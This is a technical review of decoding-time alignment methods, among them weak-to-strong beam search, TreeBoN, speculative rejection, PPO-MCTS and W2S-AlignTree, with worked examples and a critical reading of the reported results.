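Best-of-N finishes every response it starts, including those that go wrong in the first sentence. Beam search, a standard technique in text generation, keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts and drops the rest as it goes. Zhou and colleagues adapted it for steering in weak-to-strong search, which extends responses by chunks of several tokens. The strong model writes the chunks, and a pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned, scores them.

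### How weak-to-strong search works

The search has three parameters: the number of partial responses it keeps (W), the number of continuations it samples for each (K), and the length of a chunk in tokens (L).

1. The program starts with W copies of the prompt.
2. The strong model writes K continuations of L tokens for each of the W texts, which makes WK candidates.
3. The small pair gives each candidate its implicit reward, log t − log u, summed over the whole response so far.
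4. The program keeps the W candidates with the highest scores and discards the others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until all W responses have ended, then returns the one with the highest score. A response that ends early keeps competing with its final score.

Suppose W and K are both 2 and every response is two chunks long. Two copies of the prompt with two continuations each give four openings:

| Opening | Score | Kept? | Scores after the second chunk |
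| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | Yes | 1.2 and 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | Yes | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | No | 2.0, had the strong model continued it |
| D | −0.2 | No | 0.1, had the strong model continued it |

The search returns A's better continuation, with a score of 1.2. It pruned opening C, which scored 0.1 below the cutoff but would have led to the best response. Best-of-4 would have finished one response from each opening and returned C's. Both methods generate eight chunks.

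Even a perfect guide can make this mistake because the running score estimates how well a response will turn out on average, and a single continuation can turn out much better than that. Dropping C gives the search two attempts at continuing A and B instead of one, which is worthwhile when early scores predict final ones well. Beam search can't go back to C later, whereas the Monte Carlo tree search that Ding and colleagues use keeps such branches available.

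The surviving responses can also become too similar. If both of A's continuations had outscored both of B's, every remaining candidate would have shared A's opening and any mistake in it.

### Best-of-N and ordinary beam search as special cases

With W = 1, K = N and chunks long enough to hold a whole response, the search becomes best-of-N with the implicit reward as its score. Setting K = 1 gives best-of-W for any chunk length, because each round produces only W candidates and the program keeps them all. It therefore writes W independent responses and picks the best. In general, one candidate in K survives each round, so a larger K prunes a larger share of candidates.

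At the opposite extreme, L = 1 and K covers the entire vocabulary. This is ordinary token-level beam search, which scores every possible next token instead of sampling a few. The strong model then has no influence on the text, because it neither selects nor scores the candidates. To restore its influence, the program would have to add the strong model's log-probability to the score. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is difficult when the models have different vocabularies, and impossible when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities.

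Searching tokens this thoroughly can also make the text worse. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) tested beam search with a token-by-token reward. It reports that, on one dataset, scores fell rapidly as the number of beams grew, and more beams helped only after the search also applied an entropy threshold.

### How far the output can drift from the strong model

Without a KL penalty, only the strong model's sampling limits how far weak-to-strong search can drift. A chunk that the strong model would produce once in a million attempts will almost never appear among 16 samples, however highly the guide would score it.

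With W = 1, the bound on best-of-N's divergence from the first section also gives a bound for the search. Each round is then best-of-K applied to one chunk, and the divergences of successive chunks add up, so the total is at most

(number of chunks) · (log K − (K − 1)/K)

Best-of-16 on complete responses moves the output by at most 1.84 nats. Dividing the same response into ten chunks and picking the best of 16 for each raises the limit to 18.4 nats. Shorter chunks therefore allow much stronger steering with the same number of samples per round. Zhou and colleagues warn that strong steering can lead to overoptimization.

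The search uses only text from the strong model, so its vocabulary doesn't have to match the pair's. The pair scores the whole response so far in each round, so if a chunk ends mid-word, the pair can encode the completed word correctly in the next round.

This also makes the search possible with a model offered through a company's API, provided that the API can continue a partly written response. Zhou and colleagues did this with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Such an API stores nothing between calls, so the prompt and the text so far have to be processed again for every new chunk. To reduce this repeated processing, they used chunks of 100 tokens, compared with 30 for the chat models they ran themselves.

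### Steering larger models with GPT-2

The first experiments used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as the guide on two tasks, each with its own gold reward model. The first task was to continue film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. The second was to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons graded the summaries. On held-out data, the sentiment classifier was right 92.8% of the time and the summary model 73.6%.

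Zhou and colleagues used the gold models to label pairs of responses and trained GPT-2 on these labels with DPO. They then used GPT-2 before and after this training to steer four untuned models: GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The search used W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5 throughout. They compared it with best-of-16, scored by the same GPT-2 pair, and with emulated fine-tuning, which mixes the models' next-token probabilities. They tested each method on 1,000 prompts with three random seeds.

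On summaries, the search earned a much higher gold reward than either alternative. On film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search with the two GPT-2 models, the only ones that shared the guide's vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues suggest that making a review cheerful mostly requires changing individual words, such as "hate" to "love", while a good summary depends on longer passages. The comparison somewhat favored emulated fine-tuning, because Zhou and colleagues reported its best result from five steering strengths but didn't adjust the search's settings.

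Three of the four large models already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2 before steering, and its guidance still improved them. A small model can therefore help steer a model that summarises better than it does. The test favoured this guide, though, because the gold model that graded the summaries had also labelled the tuned GPT-2's training data.

The best settings differed between the two tasks. With 16 candidates per round, film reviews were best with W = 1 and K = 16, which keeps only one response and is the harshest pruning possible. Summaries were best with W = 8 and K = 2, which drops only half of the candidates. Short chunks worked best for reviews and chunks of intermediate length for summaries. This is probably because a review's tone is clear from its first few words, so an early score is reliable. The quality of a summary depends more on what comes later, and keeping several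 alternatives stops openings like C in the example from being dropped. Someone applying the search to a new task would have to tune these settings again.

### Results on AlpacaEval

Zhou and colleagues then steered models that already followed instructions and tested them on the second version of AlpacaEval. As guides, they used two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that others had published, rather than training their own: Zephyr (zephyr-7b-beta and its untuned version, mistral-7b-sft-beta) and Tulu (tulu-2-dpo-7b and tulu-2-7b). The table gives length-controlled win rates against gpt-4-turbo. By themselves, the tuned Zephyr model scored 13.2% and the tuned Tulu model 9.5%.

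| Strong model | No steering | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

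Best-of-N used the same pair to choose among N = WK complete responses. W and K were both 4 for the two smallest models and both 2 for the others, so the 70-billion-parameter models generated only four candidates per round.

Both pairs improved all five models, including one that wins more than three times as often as the guide. But much of the gain comes from the guide's score and not from pruning. With the Zephyr pair, Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained 3.5 percentage points from the search, and best-of-4 alone provided 2.2 of them. Across the five models, the search beat best-of-N by 0.5 to 1.8 points with Zephyr and by 1.2 to 3.5 points with Tulu. A win rate from 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so most of these differences would be unconvincing individually. But the search beat best-of-N in all ten comparisons, and two independent reward models also scored the search higher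 in all ten, so the advantage of pruning is probably real but small.

The evidence that the search beats best-of-N is weakest for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Zhou and colleagues describe the search as significantly better, but without the length correction, the two methods' win rates were 12.6% and 12.5% with Zephyr, and both were 13.2% with Tulu. Chunks of 100 tokens leave few opportunities to prune. Someone using a model through a paid API would lose little by choosing best-of-N, which is simpler.

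Emulated fine-tuning could be used only with the two Llama 2 models, because the others have different vocabularies, and it changed their length-controlled win rates by no more than about a point. The search did better overall, but for Llama-2-70B-chat with the Tulu pair, both reward models gave emulated fine-tuning slightly higher scores.

A further test confirmed that the guide is essential. Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary beam search on four of the strong models, looking for the text to which each model itself assigned the highest probability. Win rates rose by at most half a point, and one fell by a full point.

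Later papers, such as *From Outcomes to Processes*, often replace the pair of small models with a reward model. This version doesn't always beat best-of-N. When *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* retested it in 2026, it scored lower than best-of-64 on helpfulness.

### TreeBoN

TreeBoN, the method that Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same kind of search on a larger scale. It divides the maximum response length into equal layers. With the default settings and a limit of 384 tokens, it works as follows:

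1. The model writes 128 openings of 96 tokens each.
2. A tuned and untuned pair scores them, and the program keeps the top quarter, 32 openings.
3. The model writes four continuations of 96 tokens for each, which makes 128 candidates again.
4. The program prunes and extends the candidates in the same way twice more, until it has 128 responses of up to 384 tokens.
5. An ordinary reward model picks the final response.

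The branching and pruning match weak-to-strong search with W = 32, K = 4 and L = 96. The first layer is the same too, because sampling four continuations from each of 32 copies of the prompt also gives 128 openings.

TreeBoN differs in using a position-weighted implicit reward as its score and in leaving the final choice to a reward model. The most important difference is that the guide is as large as the model that writes the text. The writing model, the tuned model and the reward model all have 8 billion parameters, so TreeBoN tests whether pruning improves on best-of-N when the guide is as capable as the writer, rather than testing weak-to-strong steering.

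Pruning also makes the final candidates less varied. Best-of-128 compares responses with 128 separate openings. In TreeBoN, at most 32 openings survive the first cut, and the final 128 responses can descend from as few as two if the highest-scoring continuations come from the same few openings. Scoring errors in the first layer can therefore carry through to the final candidates.

Qiu and colleagues compared TreeBoN with best-of-128 from the same model, which generates the same number of tokens. They used four datasets of instructions, conversations and textbook questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives TreeBoN's average win rate, with the range across the datasets in parentheses, for guides built from two different tuned models:

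| Maximum length | SFR-Iterative-DPO guide | LLaMA3-iterative-DPO guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 192 tokens | 63% (61–65%) | 62% (61–64%) |
| 384 tokens | 63% (60–65%) | 57% (54–62%) |
| 576 tokens | 59% (55–61%) | 53% (47–58%) |
| 768 tokens | 57% (55–58%) | 50% (47–52%) |

The headline win rate of 60% to 65% holds for short responses. The advantage shrinks as the token limit rises, and with the second guide it is gone at 768 tokens. The first guide's win rates fell on all four datasets between 384 and 768 tokens, although Qiu and colleagues describe them as steadily high. One possible cause is that a short limit cuts off many responses, which favours the search because early pruning keeps openings that get to the point. A longer limit would remove this advantage by letting best-of-N finish its answers. Another possible cause is that the position weights make the score depend mostly on the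 opening, which indicates less about the quality of a long response than of a short one.

The shape of the tree mattered little. Trees with three, four or five layers had win rates of 63% to 64% at 192 tokens and 59% to 63% at 384, and two children per parent did about as well as four. These differences are too small to separate from noise. All of these trees use the same amount of computation on every layer. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) includes this as one option, but also varies the number of candidates from block to block while keeping the total computation fixed. If the opening largely determines how a response turns out, it makes sense to use more of the computation there.

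### How much the tree itself contributes

TreeBoN differs from its baseline in both the search and the score, so the win rates above don't isolate the benefit of pruning. Qiu and colleagues ran a better comparison, using the weighted implicit reward to choose among 128 complete responses, with no tree. Across two guides and four maximum lengths, TreeBoN's win rate was 3.6 points higher on average, ranging from 2 points lower to 10 points higher. Part of the gain may come from TreeBoN's use of a reward model to select the final response. As in weak-to-strong search, the guide's score accounts for much of the improvement.

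With 8 openings instead of 128, TreeBoN uses about 6.3% of the computation of best-of-128, and Qiu and colleagues report that it still wins 54.5% of comparisons. The reported standard error is 2.9 points, which puts the result only 1.6 standard errors from a tie. That standard error was calculated as if three runs on the same 100 prompts were 300 independent comparisons, so the real error could be as large as 5 points.

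The result is therefore close to chance, but even a tie would be impressive with a sixteenth of the computation. Larger trees with 16, 32 and 64 openings won 55% to 56% against the same baseline, so the small tree is unlikely to be much worse than best-of-128. The guide's score may again explain part of the result, because Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether using it to choose among eight complete responses would work equally well.

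### The missing comparison with the tuned model

In TreeBoN's main setup, the model that writes the text is also the one from which DPO training started, so it is the untuned half of the guide's pair. A user who has the 8-billion-parameter guide therefore already has an aligned model of the same size as the writing model, and could use it to answer directly.

Qiu and colleagues don't report TreeBoN's win rate against ordinary or best-of-N sampling from the tuned model. The closest test compares TreeBoN, using 64 openings, with beam search for the tuned model's most probable text. TreeBoN won 55% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 58% at 384. This is a weak baseline, since Zhou and colleagues found that the same kind of beam search improved chat models little or not at all.

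In a separate experiment on GSM8K, the tuned models appear to have written the solutions, and a reward model trained to score each step chose among them. With one tuned model and a limit of 384 tokens, best-of-128 solved 97.3% of 100 problems and TreeBoN solved 95.7%. With a limit of 192 tokens, which cuts many solutions short, TreeBoN solved 51.0% and best-of-128 solved 43.7%. In the main experiments, where the untuned model wrote the solutions and an ordinary reward model scored them, best-of-128 solved only 62% at 384 tokens. Because the reward model also changed, the tuned model may not account for all of the improvement. But the experiment gives no evidence that a tree is still useful when a tuned model has room to finish its answers.

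Weak-to-strong search avoids this objection because its guides are much worse than the models they steer. Using Zephyr's answers instead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's would lower the win rate from 34.4% to 13.2%.

### Speculative rejection

A simpler way to save computation is to start with many responses and drop the worst partway through, without branching again. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) developed this idea around graphics processor (GPU) memory in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. A model stores intermediate results for every token it writes, so long responses fill the memory. Best-of-N must leave room for all of its responses to reach full length, so most of the memory is empty at the start.

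Speculative rejection fills this space by starting more responses. When the memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the program drops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue until the memory fills up again. The program returns the finished response with the highest reward.

Suppose the memory holds 240,000 tokens. The program can start 4,800 responses and write 50 tokens of each. Dropping half of them leaves room for the other 2,400 to reach 100 tokens, and after five such cuts, the remaining 150 can reach 1,600. The model generates 840,000 tokens in all. Finishing all 4,800 responses would take 7.7 million, while best-of-150, which also fits in the memory, would take 240,000. On the same GPU, the method therefore samples many more openings than best-of-N but generates 3.5 times as many tokens.

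Qiu and colleagues describe an earlier version, with a single cut, as TreeBoN with two layers and one child per parent. This is roughly right, but their algorithm ties the number of survivors to the number of children, so with one child per parent it would keep every opening, and the two-layer case requires setting the share of survivors separately. The later version has as many layers as memory allows.

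Sun and colleagues tested speculative rejection on the AlpacaFarm instructions. On one H100 GPU, best-of-N could generate at most 120 responses in a single batch. With Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,920 to 3,840 responses, to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one GPU. They ran best-of-N with a standard software library and speculative rejection with their own optimised code, which may account for some of the gap.

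They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare responses with those of best-of-120, using a different reward model to guide the selection. The table gives length-controlled win rates:

| Strong model | Best-of-960 | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 68.1% | 77.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.3% | 57.9% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 54.0% | 58.8% |

The Mistral result is what we would expect if speculative rejection approximates best-of-N with a very large N. The Llama-3-8B result is harder to explain, because speculative rejection did far better than the method it imitates. Best-of-N had already stopped improving, which suggests that the reward model's highest-scoring responses were no longer the ones GPT-4-Turbo preferred. Early cuts may remove some responses that begin badly but would have earned a high final score. The gain was smaller for the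 instruction-tuned model, whose short responses allow fewer cuts.

Dropping fewer responses at each cut leads to a higher final reward, because fewer potential winners are lost, but it takes slightly longer. The method depends on early scores predicting final ones, which is uncertain for ordinary reward models. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with 1,000 responses to a request for help with robbing a bank account. Dropping every response that scored lower at the 256th token than the eventual winner did would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. However, nobody knows that threshold in advance, and the example is easy because a refusal and a list of instructions differ from the first sentence.

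Qiu and colleagues found the earlier version no better than best-of-N. With about as many generated tokens as best-of-16, it won 49.7% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 48.8% at 384. But this test could hardly have shown a benefit, because dropping 30% of responses halfway through saves only enough tokens for three more openings, 19 instead of 16. Even if the cut never removed the best response and GPT-4 agreed perfectly with the reward model, the method would win only 19/35 of comparisons, or 54%. The large gains that Sun and colleagues report come from starting with thousands of openings in memory that would otherwise be empty. A service that already fills its GPU memory with many users' requests would benefit much less.

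## Monte Carlo tree search with a small model as guide

Beam search can't return to a branch it has dropped, so in the earlier example it missed the best response, which started with opening C. Monte Carlo tree search stores every branch it has started and can go back to any of them if the others turn out worse than they first seemed.

The prompt is the root of the tree, and every other node is the prompt plus some text. The search grows the tree by repeating four steps:

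1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branch down to a node that it hasn't continued yet.
2. Expansion: the language model proposes continuations of that node, which become new nodes.
3. Evaluation: the guide scores the text.
4. Backup: the program uses the score to update every node on the path back to the root and adds one to their visit counts.

The original 2006 algorithm evaluated a node by playing the game to the end, often with random moves, which explains the name "Monte Carlo". The two main methods below skip this step and estimate the node's value instead, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did in 2017.

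### Reusing the value model from reinforcement learning

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF in 2023, trains the language model together with a value model. The value model predicts from an unfinished response how much reward the language model will go on to earn, minus its KL penalty. Developers usually discard the value model after training, but *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to guide a search called PPO-MCTS. Like the value function in Controlled Decoding, the value model learned from unfinished text generated by the model it guides.

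For each token of the response, PPO-MCTS runs S rounds of the four steps. In the selection step, it chooses the token a that maximises

Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s + a))

Here s is the text so far, a is a candidate next token, Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found after adding a, p is the language model's probability for a, and N counts visits. The second term is an exploration bonus, weighted by c, which is large for tokens that the language model gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. After S rounds, the program picks the next token according to how often the search visited each option. The program can return to a branch while it is choosing a token, but not once it has chosen.

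An untried token has no average, so Liu and colleagues start its Q at the value of the text before it. Standard practice starts Q at zero, but PPO's values can run into the tens, so they outweigh the exploration bonus and keep the search on one path.

One experiment ran the search for 50 rounds per token on GPT-2 Large, which PPO had trained to continue negative text in a positive tone. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

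| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO model alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value model applied to each token, no tree | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |

Without the tree search, applying the same value model to each token gave much less positive and less fluent text. Human raters also found the text produced with the search more positive, by 49% to 27%. But they found it less relevant to the prompt, by 37% to 44%, and the gap was wider when the goal was a negative tone. The paper's claim that the search keeps text on topic is therefore too strong.

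The gains were much smaller on chat, the task closest to ordinary preferences. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and HH-RLHF prompts, the search raised the average reward only from 1.718 to 1.753. Its win rate among human raters was 5 percentage points higher than the PPO model's. Using the reward model to score unfinished text lowered the average reward to 1.700. The tone of a 20-token continuation is probably much easier to predict than the quality of a chat response of up to 256 tokens.

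These experiments used a value model about as large as the language model, so they don't test whether a small model can guide the search. Liu and colleagues estimate that PPO-MCTS takes 2S times as long as generating text without search, where S is the number of search rounds per token. With the 20 rounds they used for chat, that is about 40 times as long, although reusing part of the tree for the next token reduces this somewhat.

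### How W2S-AlignTree works

W2S-AlignTree, which Ding and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, replaces the value model with the implicit reward from a pair of models, one tuned and one untuned. It can write text in chunks of several tokens. Each round starts again from the prompt, and the program doesn't commit to any text until the search is over, so even the last round can return to a different first chunk.

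In the selection step, the program moves from each node to the continuation with the highest value of

R + c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N) · (1 + w · H)

where

- R is the highest score the guide has given to the node or to text that continues it,
- P is the strong model's probability for the chunk, averaged over its tokens as a geometric mean,
- N is the node's visit count and N(parent) is that of the node above it,
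- H is the entropy of the strong model's next-token distribution at that node,
- c and w set the weights of exploration and entropy.

The formula resembles the one in PPO-MCTS, apart from the entropy term. Strong models often give nearly all the probability to one continuation, which can keep the search on a single path. The entropy term raises the exploration bonus where the strong model is unsure what to write next. This assumes that uncertain positions are worth exploring, as they were in Hu and colleagues' selective steering.

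When the program reaches a node without continuations, the strong model writes K chunks of L tokens each. The pair scores each new text by its implicit reward, log t − log u, summed over the whole response so far. The program then passes the highest score up to the root.

As in beam search, the pair's vocabulary can differ from the strong model's. But P and H require the strong model's token probabilities, so W2S-AlignTree can't run on a commercial interface that returns only text.

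### One round with numbers

Return to the four openings from the beam search example, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, but suppose that responses are now many chunks long. Let c be 1.5, w be 0.3 and K be 4. The first round created the four openings. The second continued A, and its best continuation scored 1.2, so A's R rose from 0.9 to 1.2. The root now has two visits, A has one and the others have none. With plausible values for P and H, the third round starts like this:

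| Opening | R | P | H | Exploration bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.93 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.70 | 2.20 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

C's bonus, for example, is 1.5 · 0.5 · √2 · (1 + 0.3 · 2.0) = 1.70. The program selects C, the opening that beam search dropped. Without the entropy term, A would score 1.84 and C 1.56, and the search would have continued with A.

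The strong model writes four continuations of C, and the guide scores them 2.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. R rises to 2.0 for both C and the root. In the next round, C has a total of 3.04 and A has 2.10, so the search goes deeper into C.

PPO-MCTS would pass averages up the tree, and C's four continuations average only 0.85. Averages make sense in a game such as Go, where an opponent chooses half the moves. Ding and colleagues use the maximum because the search has to return only one response, so a branch is as good as the best text it contains. However, the maximum also favours text that the guide has overrated.

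The paper gives two versions of this update. In the main text, a node's R becomes the highest score among its continuations, so R falls if they all score lower than the node. The pseudocode in the appendix keeps the node's own score if that is higher. Under that version, an overrated opening never loses its score, and the search moves away from it only because its exploration bonus shrinks with each visit.

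### Choosing the final response

When a chunk completes a response, the program sets its R to minus infinity so that the search won't extend it. After the last round, the program finds the nodes that are one chunk away from a complete response and keeps the M nodes with the highest R. It then reranks the responses that follow from these nodes by the guide's score for the complete text. If the search hasn't completed any response, the program returns the text with the highest R, which may stop mid-sentence.

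The main text and the appendix also give different formulas for the final ranking. The pseudocode uses the difference log t − log u, which is the implicit reward. The main text, including in the published version, uses the ratio log t / log u. Because log-probabilities are negative, ranking by the ratio favours the wrong responses. Suppose tuning raises one response's log-probability from −50 to −40 and lowers another's from −50 to −60. The differences are +10 and −10, but the ratios are 0.8 and 1.2, so the response that tuning made less likely ranks higher by the ratio.

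The ratio is probably a misprint. Ding and colleagues say that best-of-N used the same final score, and best-of-N raised GPT-2 Large's average gold reward on film reviews from 1.95 to 4.03, whereas a reversed ranking would have lowered it.

### Film reviews and summaries

The first tests largely repeat the set-up of Zhou and colleagues, with a GPT-2 pair as the guide for film reviews and Reddit summaries and gold reward models as the graders. On reviews, W2S-AlignTree beat beam search with all eight strong models, by 4.69 to 4.49 on average, while best-of-16 averaged 4.01. The results on summaries varied more:

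| Strong model | No steering | Best-of-16 | Beam search | W2S-AlignTree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.60 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.20 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
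| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.42 | 2.46 |

The tuned GPT-2 scored 0.12 by itself, well below every unsteered 7- and 8-billion-parameter model, so here too the guide improved models that summarise much better than it does.

The abstract's main claim is that W2S-AlignTree raises Llama-3-8B's reward score on summaries from 1.89 to 2.19, a relative improvement of 15.9%. The 1.89 is the score with beam search, and the model scored 1.57 without steering. The percentage means little, because adding 10 to every score would leave all preferences the same but shrink the improvement to 2.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a summary whose reward is 0.30 higher should win about 57% of comparisons, which is a better measure of the gain.

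The comparison also favours W2S-AlignTree because Ding and colleagues tuned its settings more. For reviews, they fixed L at 1 after preliminary tests and reported the best of three values of c. For summaries, they chose the best of nine combinations of L and c. They say they looked for the best settings for every method, but they list only one combination for beam search (W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5). Zhou and colleagues had found that a different W and K worked best for film reviews, so beam search could probably have scored higher on that task.

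The lead of 0.30 with Llama-3-8B is too large to be explained by choosing the best of nine runs. Scores varied by only a few hundredths between random seeds, so that choice would account for perhaps 0.05 of the lead. Better settings for beam search could reduce the lead by more.

### Following instructions

The next test used the published models Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the untuned Llama-3.2-1B as the guide. The prompts came from OASST1, a collection of conversations with assistants, and the table gives scores from a reward model trained on that dataset.

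| Strong model | No steering | Best-of-N | Beam search | W2S-AlignTree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.68 | −1.28 | −0.56 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.75 | −1.22 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Tulu-2-7B | −0.13 | 0.46 | −0.73 | 0.72 |
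| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

W2S-AlignTree scored highest with six of the eight models, and beam search did with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two newest chat models and the two a user would be most likely to choose. For each model, the same method also scored highest under UltraRM-13B, a general-purpose reward model.

The guide alone scored 0.64, higher than W2S-AlignTree with the untuned Llama-3-8B (−0.10) or Llama-2-7B (−0.50). UltraRM-13B also rated the guide's responses above those of both steered models. Someone with these models would therefore get better answers from the 1-billion-parameter guide alone. Steering beats the guide only when the strong model already follows instructions reasonably well or, like Qwen2.5-7B, scores well without tuning.

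Ding and colleagues repeated the test with an even smaller pair, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and its untuned version. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored lower with W2S-AlignTree than without steering, 1.14 against 1.45 on the OASST1 reward model and 1.04 against 1.12 on UltraRM-13B. Llama-2-7B-chat's score fell from 0.79 to 0.73 on the OASST1 model but rose on UltraRM-13B. Tuning had raised the small Qwen model's score by only 0.23, compared with 1.46 for the Llama guide, so the difference between the two small Qwen models probably carries much less information about quality.

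Some of these changes are too small to interpret. UltraRM-13B's score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without steering is 0.62 in the experiment with the Llama guide and 1.12 in the one with the Qwen guide, although neither baseline uses a guide. The score of 1.04 would be an improvement over the lower baseline.

### Which parts of the search matter

Ding and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the algorithm. The table adds their beam search results for comparison.

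| Version | Reviews, GPT-2 XL | Reviews, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, GPT-2 XL | Summaries, Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 4.35 | 4.53 | 0.48 | 1.89 |
| Standard Monte Carlo tree search | 3.67 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Latest score passed up, no P or H | 4.09 | 3.89 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| Latest score passed up, P but no H | 4.39 | 4.57 | 0.64 | 2.12 |
| Average passed up | 3.47 | 3.29 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
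| Mix of average and maximum passed up | 4.16 | 4.66 | 0.61 | 1.85 |
| Full W2S-AlignTree | 4.51 | 4.80 | 0.84 | 2.18 |

Standard Monte Carlo tree search, which averages past scores and ignores the strong model's probabilities, can return to an abandoned branch but still did worse than beam search in three of the four tests. On summaries with Llama-3-8B, it scored below the 1.57 that the model gets without steering. Replacing the maximum with an average had nearly the same effect.

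Adding the strong model's probability to the selection formula raised Llama-3-8B's summary score from 1.63 to 2.12. This may also help explain why best-of-16 made summaries from three strong models worse, while W2S-AlignTree, with the same guide, improved all of them. Best-of-16 chooses among the candidates using only GPT-2's scores, whereas W2S-AlignTree first directs the search toward text that is likely under the strong model, though its final ranking still depends on the guide alone.

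Entropy seems to matter less. The version with P but without the entropy term H scored 0.06 to 0.23 below the full method. That version also passed the latest score up the tree instead of the maximum, so entropy may account for only part of the difference. On reviews, it beat beam search by only 0.04 with either model.

The best settings depended on the task and the model. Single-token chunks worked best for reviews and slightly longer ones for summaries, which matches what Zhou and colleagues found for beam search. Values of c from 1 to 2 were the most reliable. Llama-3-8B did best with an entropy weight w of about 0.3 to 0.4, and GPT-2 XL did best with a lower one.

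### Comparing searches at equal computation

Some of W2S-AlignTree's lead may also come from extra computation. Beam search with the settings above generates 800 tokens to return a 50-token film review. With single-token chunks, the tree search needs at least 50 rounds to complete one review, and more each time it returns to another branch. The paper doesn't report how many rounds it ran, so readers can't tell which method generated more text.

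Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) come closer to a fair comparison in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*. They tested five searches with one learned value function, including on an alignment task in which a reward model grades the responses. Two of the searches resemble beam search and depth-first search with pruning. The other three are Monte Carlo searches, including one that commits to each token before going on, as PPO-MCTS does, and one that restarts from the prompt every round, as W2S-AlignTree does. They note that restarting lets a search keep using more tokens to improve its result. They also point out that earlier papers tended to match methods by the number of generations, although expanding and scoring nodes takes extra computation. But they typically build the value function from the model it steers, so their results don't apply directly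 to a weak guide.

Evidence from reasoning tasks conflicts on whether Monte Carlo tree search is efficient. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) leaves it out of its experiments because earlier work had found searches that look several steps ahead to be inefficient. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) reports that it generated fewer tokens than beam search and was slightly more accurate. The saving grew when the program stopped as soon as it found a good solution, because beam search has by then already spent tokens on all of its other candidates. This advantage may not carry over to preferences, since there is rarely a point at which a chat response is clearly correct and the search can stop.

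A fixed token budget also changes how a search should proceed. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) presents a search that explores many branches at first, then concentrates on completing the best ones as its tokens run out. This search did better on mathematics than searches that ignore the remaining budget. The same schedule could keep W2S-AlignTree from ending without a complete response, although nobody seems to have tried it for steering toward user preferences.

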